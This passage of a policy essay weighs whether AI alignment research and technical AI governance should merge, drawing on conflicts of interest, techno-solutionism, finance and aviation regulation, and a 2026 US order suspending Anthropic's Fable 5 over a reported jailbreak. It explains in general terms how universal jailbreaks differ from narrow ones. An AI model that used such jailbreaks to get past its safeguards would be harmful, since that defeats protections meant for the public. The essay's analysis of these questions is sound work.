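A single field could still contain specialists. In medicine, surgeons and epidemiologists do very different work after several years of common training. Technical governance would also need a core worth teaching to everyone in the field. Plausible subjects include statistics, how developers train and test models, and how regulators enforce rules, but these would probably fill a year of study at most. That is enough shared material to justify a common course, but it is a rather weak argument for a single profession.

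*Techies Wanted*, a guide to policy careers for people with technical backgrounds, says that most of the roles it describes need neither an extensive political background nor unusually good social skills. It gives the example of hardware engineers, who could make many crucial contributions to rules about compute from a purely technical position. This answers the worry that technical people can't help with governance, but it also weakens the case for a merger, because people who can contribute without political training don't need a new discipline to provide it.

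### Drifting towards what regulators can measure

Regulators need tests that work this year, while research on how models acquire wrong goals may not produce anything an inspector can use for a decade. If both kinds of work compete for the same grants and jobs, the work regulators want will tend to get them. Alignment research might then shrink to what people can already measure, which may not include the failures that matter most in more capable systems.

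Nobody can measure this effect yet, since no merged field exists. The nearest evidence comes from companies. An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute cites Kenneth Bamberger's finding that firms' routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulation is meant to uncover. Firms also tend to interpret new duties to suit their existing staff and procedures. The essay predicts that AI risk management on its present course will produce more and more technical practices that fit the workflows of large AI companies without reducing harm enough. Academic researchers have different incentives from companies, but they also choose projects that somebody will fund.

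Separate fields can also let researchers drift from their original purpose. Some technical projects are meant to reduce a policy's drawbacks, such as software that lets outside researchers study a model without downloading its parameters. *Techies Wanted* warns that people who don't understand the policy's purpose could drift into related work that doesn't have this benefit. Closer contact with governance would help them avoid this. A merged field could also reserve part of its budget for research with no immediate use, although someone would have to defend that money whenever a regulator urgently needed a new test.

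### Builders who certify their own safeguards

Because AISI is both a funder and a tester, it could end up judging methods it had paid for. A merged field might make such conflicts common. A researcher might invent a way to monitor models, help write the standard for monitoring, and later judge whether a developer has met it. Even if she is honest, she will probably be slow to notice flaws in her own method.

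The Knight essay describes a similar problem with companies. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who study regulation, argue that firms lack independence, an especially serious weakness when they monitor themselves. Even when firms are sincere, the public may not trust standards they wrote. The essay therefore recommends that governments rely less on developers and bring outside experts into decisions about where and how to reduce risk.

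However, an examiner's independence, like any outside auditor's, depends mostly on who pays them and who can end their contract. Accountants who prepare a company's books have much the same training as the auditors who check those books, and an auditor without that training would be easier to fool. A merged field could likewise keep certifiers independent of the builders who share their training.

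This is harder in a small field. Suppose only 40 people can judge a certain safeguard, and 30 of them have worked for its developer, taken its money or written papers with its staff. A strict rule on conflicts of interest would leave ten. Some of those will be busy, and others may hope to work for the developer one day. The best remedy would be to train more people, whichever field they belonged to.

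### Technical answers to political questions

Reuel and colleagues warn of techno-solutionism, which means relying only on technical fixes for complicated social problems that often involve disagreements about values. They fear that such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems that need fixing. Their warning matters more than most because they are trying to recruit engineers for governance.

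The Knight essay illustrates the danger with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. After the levees failed, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, and better levees did not fix those problems. The essay argues that AI policy makes a similar mistake when it concentrates on models. Official frameworks call for many tools, including consultation with the people an AI system affects, but institutions favour technical testing.

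Another of its examples comes from the car industry, where manufacturers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even if a contract forbids it. An AI developer must likewise decide whether to allow for people who hold very long conversations with a chatbot, which can make its safety training less effective. An engineer can measure how quickly this happens, but deciding which uses the developer should have foreseen also requires knowledge of how people behave and a view about who should bear the cost when someone gets hurt.

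Supporters of a merger could reply that it would involve political scientists when engineers choose which problems to work on. That would help if the political scientists had real influence over budgets and appointments. If machine-learning researchers held most of the senior posts, the merged field might just give technical solutions a more official name. The Singapore Consensus states that developing better tools alone does little to promote a fair distribution of benefits or checks on power. Alignment and governance researchers can advise on both, but voters, legislators and courts have to make the choices.

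### What misunderstanding costs

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, got access to a small sample of unpublished documents by governance researchers. The researchers all seemed to assume that developers could build a safe and competitive AI for a reasonable investment in safety. Governance would then need to stop some developers from spending too little on safety and racing ahead. But many technical researchers had come to doubt that any feasible investment would be enough, and thought the world might need to limit or stop AI development at some point.

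Both groups called this "global coordination", but they would have wanted different policies. Suppose governments require every developer to spend 20% of its budget on safety. If 20% is enough, the rule solves the problem the governance researchers had in mind. If no amount is enough, disaster would follow even if every developer obeyed the rule, and the rule could make matters worse by reassuring the public.

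This is the best documented example of a misunderstanding between the two groups, but the sample was small and other explanations are possible. One person who replied to Dai estimated that extreme cooperation had only about a 5% chance, and was content for some governance researchers to work on more likely measures and build credibility. Those researchers may have understood the technical pessimism and chosen to work on something more achievable.

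Dai suggested a private forum where researchers could discuss such doubts frankly. He also observed that most safety researchers didn't think it was their job to produce evidence of how hard the problem is. A merged field might make producing that evidence somebody's job, but a grant from a funder could do the same.

By 2023 the misunderstanding seemed to have shifted from the two research fields to researchers and officials. Another forum writer, who had spoken to about five people in or near government, found that they still saw the problem as making every company pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building a system safely. The writer grouped governance researchers at several non-profits with the technical pessimists. If the writer's impression was right, merging the two fields would not remove the misunderstanding.

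### The order against Fable 5

A possible recent case is much more public. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5.

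Anthropic's defence depends on a technical distinction between universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks, and narrow ones, which work only in particular circumstances. The company said no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that it didn't think any developer could currently prevent all narrow ones. IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed the government's example amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. In effect, it claimed that the jailbreak added little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what other tools already posed.

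If Anthropic is right, officials mistook a common, limited weakness for a general failure, and people worldwide lost access to a useful product. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* notes that the Pentagon had recently named the company a supply-chain risk after disputes over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Politics may explain the order better than confusion does. Or officials may have known the jailbreak was narrow and still decided it was too dangerous in such a capable model.

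Anthropic's publicity may have contributed. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that the company had warned for months about the hacking abilities of this class of model, and then had to argue that existing models could do similar things. Both claims can be true, since a model may be dangerous in general while a particular jailbreak reveals nothing new. An official who had heard only the warnings could easily have missed this distinction.

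The US government also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so it had access to people who could explain what a narrow jailbreak was. If the order was a mistake, their knowledge probably didn't reach the officials who issued it, or those officials ignored it. Requiring officials to consult the testers before acting would address this more directly than merging the two fields. Anthropic asked for a legal process that is transparent, fair and technically grounded, according to Rediff's *Anthropic Slams US' Suspension of Fable 5, Mythos 5 as 'Misunderstanding'* (2026).

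Some misunderstandings are about vocabulary. Some public commenters on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) were confused about related terms such as "frontier AI" and "foundation model", and some asked about jargon such as "marginal risk", the idea at the centre of Anthropic's defence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a regularly updated glossary, workshops across the research communities, surveys of how researchers, officials and companies use key terms, and tests of whether clearer definitions improve people's understanding. These projects are cheap, and it would be sensible to find out how much confusion they remove before reorganising two fields.

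*Techies Wanted* describes an influential policymaker who didn't know that people can retrain a finished model with a small fraction of the compute needed to build it. Learning this reportedly made the policymaker favour restrictions on some open-weight models. The story is second-hand, but if it is true, the misunderstanding came from one missing fact, which someone could supply without merging the two fields.

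### How finance and aviation divide the work

In a footnote, Reuel and colleagues mention finance as a possible parallel. Regulatory technology, or RegTech, helps financial firms follow rules, and supervisory technology, or SupTech, helps officials oversee those firms. Bank staff and supervisors may use similar statistical methods, but they have different employers and duties.

The supervision of banks' risk models is a good example. Under international rules agreed in 1996, a bank could use its own model to estimate its possible trading losses, and the estimate helped determine how much capital it had to hold. The model estimated a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. Supervisors then compared these estimates with the actual results over 250 days, roughly a year of trading. Four or fewer days with larger losses were acceptable, five to nine could raise the bank's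 capital requirement, and ten or more normally did.

An accurate model would have 2.5 breaches a year on average and about an 11% chance of five or more. A model whose limit was breached on 2% of days, twice as often as it should be, would still have a 44% chance of four or fewer. Supervisors therefore needed statisticians who understood how weak the test was, and lawyers and officials who could decide what to do about a doubtful result. They hired both without merging financial mathematics and financial law into one field.

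AI regulators would have a harder job than bank regulators, who can compare a bank's loss estimates with new results every trading day. AI regulators can't wait for repeated catastrophes to check whether a model is safe. Having the same training as the people they supervise makes it easier for supervisors to check calculations, but they may still fail to question the assumptions behind them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks' models badly underestimated possible losses, and supervisors failed to correct them in time.

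In aviation, engineers at manufacturers and regulators also have similar training. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, came from committees that included both. It sets stricter requirements where a failure would be more dangerous. For the most critical software, someone other than the developer must carry out many of the checks. This independence applies to particular tasks, so the developer and the checker can belong to the same profession.

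The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also lets some employees of manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. This saves the government from hiring a second set of experts, but it puts those employees under pressure from their bosses. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, Congress gave the FAA more control over who does this work and banned managers from interfering with it. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can recommend new rules but not impose them, so it isn't judging its own work when it criticises the FAA's rules.

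American aviation also has a partial answer to the worry about drift. NASA carries out long-term aeronautical research but doesn't certify civil aircraft, so its researchers don't have to show that every project would be useful to an inspector. Governments could similarly fund basic alignment research through one body and AI testing through another.

Both industries have shared technical standards and let people move between companies and regulators, but they keep building separate from approval. Neither is a perfect guide for AI, because aircraft engineers understand wing failures far better than alignment researchers understand why models acquire wrong goals, and institutions can divide work more easily when everyone agrees what it is.

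### Three arrangements

The two fields could cooperate without merging. They could keep their own degrees and journals but agree on standards of evidence and create joint posts, in which someone works for both a technical team and a policy office. Alternatively, a small third field could specialise in translating between them, which is close to what Baker and Reuel and colleagues had in mind.

| | One field | Two fields with shared standards and joint posts | A separate bridging field |
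|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A common core for everyone, then specialisation | Separate degrees, with people in joint posts learning on the job | A small group trains in both subjects |
| Funding | One budget, in which theory competes with treaties | Separate budgets and some money for joint posts | A third budget, which funders may find easy to cut |
| Peer review | Mixed panels | Separate journals, with mixed panels for joint work | Its own journals and reviewers |
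| Independence | Strict rules needed, as builders and certifiers may be close colleagues | Easier to keep builders and certifiers apart | Weaker if developers hire most of the specialists |

Mixed peer review can reject more good papers. Suppose a machine-learning reviewer and a legal reviewer would each accept a good paper 70% of the time. If both must approve it and they decide independently, only 49% of good papers get through. An editor can reduce the problem by asking each reviewer to judge only the part they understand, but somebody still has to decide whether the parts fit together. *An Alignment Journal* announces plans for a peer-reviewed journal devoted to alignment, so at least some researchers want their own venue.

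If governance and alignment shared a budget, one committee would have to settle both the value of alignment theory and an existing dispute within governance over whether to fund more research or more advocacy. *An Activist View of AI Governance* estimates that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate and argues that the ratio should be reversed. Its author runs an advocacy organisation and was raising money for it, so the estimate needs some caution.

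Whether a bridging field is worthwhile depends on how often work fails because specialists in the two fields misunderstand each other. In the earlier example, ten pairs of specialists could produce 50 usable results a year if nothing went wrong. If misunderstandings cause 30% to fail, they produce 35, or 1.75 per person. Adding two translators who reduce failures to 10% raises the total to 45, or about 2.05 per person. But if only 10% fail without translators and adding them reduces this to 5%, output per person falls from 2.25 to 2.16, and the money would be better spent on more specialists.

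Translators could also become a third group that the other two ignore. A joint post reduces this risk because it gives the person in it a role in decisions, while a translator without such a role can only offer to explain. In the Fable 5 case, for example, a government tester with a formal say in the order could have explained the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks before anyone signed it.

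Nobody has measured the failure rate that would decide between these arrangements. Researchers could start by sampling rules that rely on a technical finding, asking the people who produced each finding whether the rule uses it correctly, and asking officials what went wrong when it doesn't. If most errors come from missing facts or unclear terms, glossaries and joint posts should be enough. The case for training researchers and officials together would be much stronger if they repeatedly misread one another even after talking.
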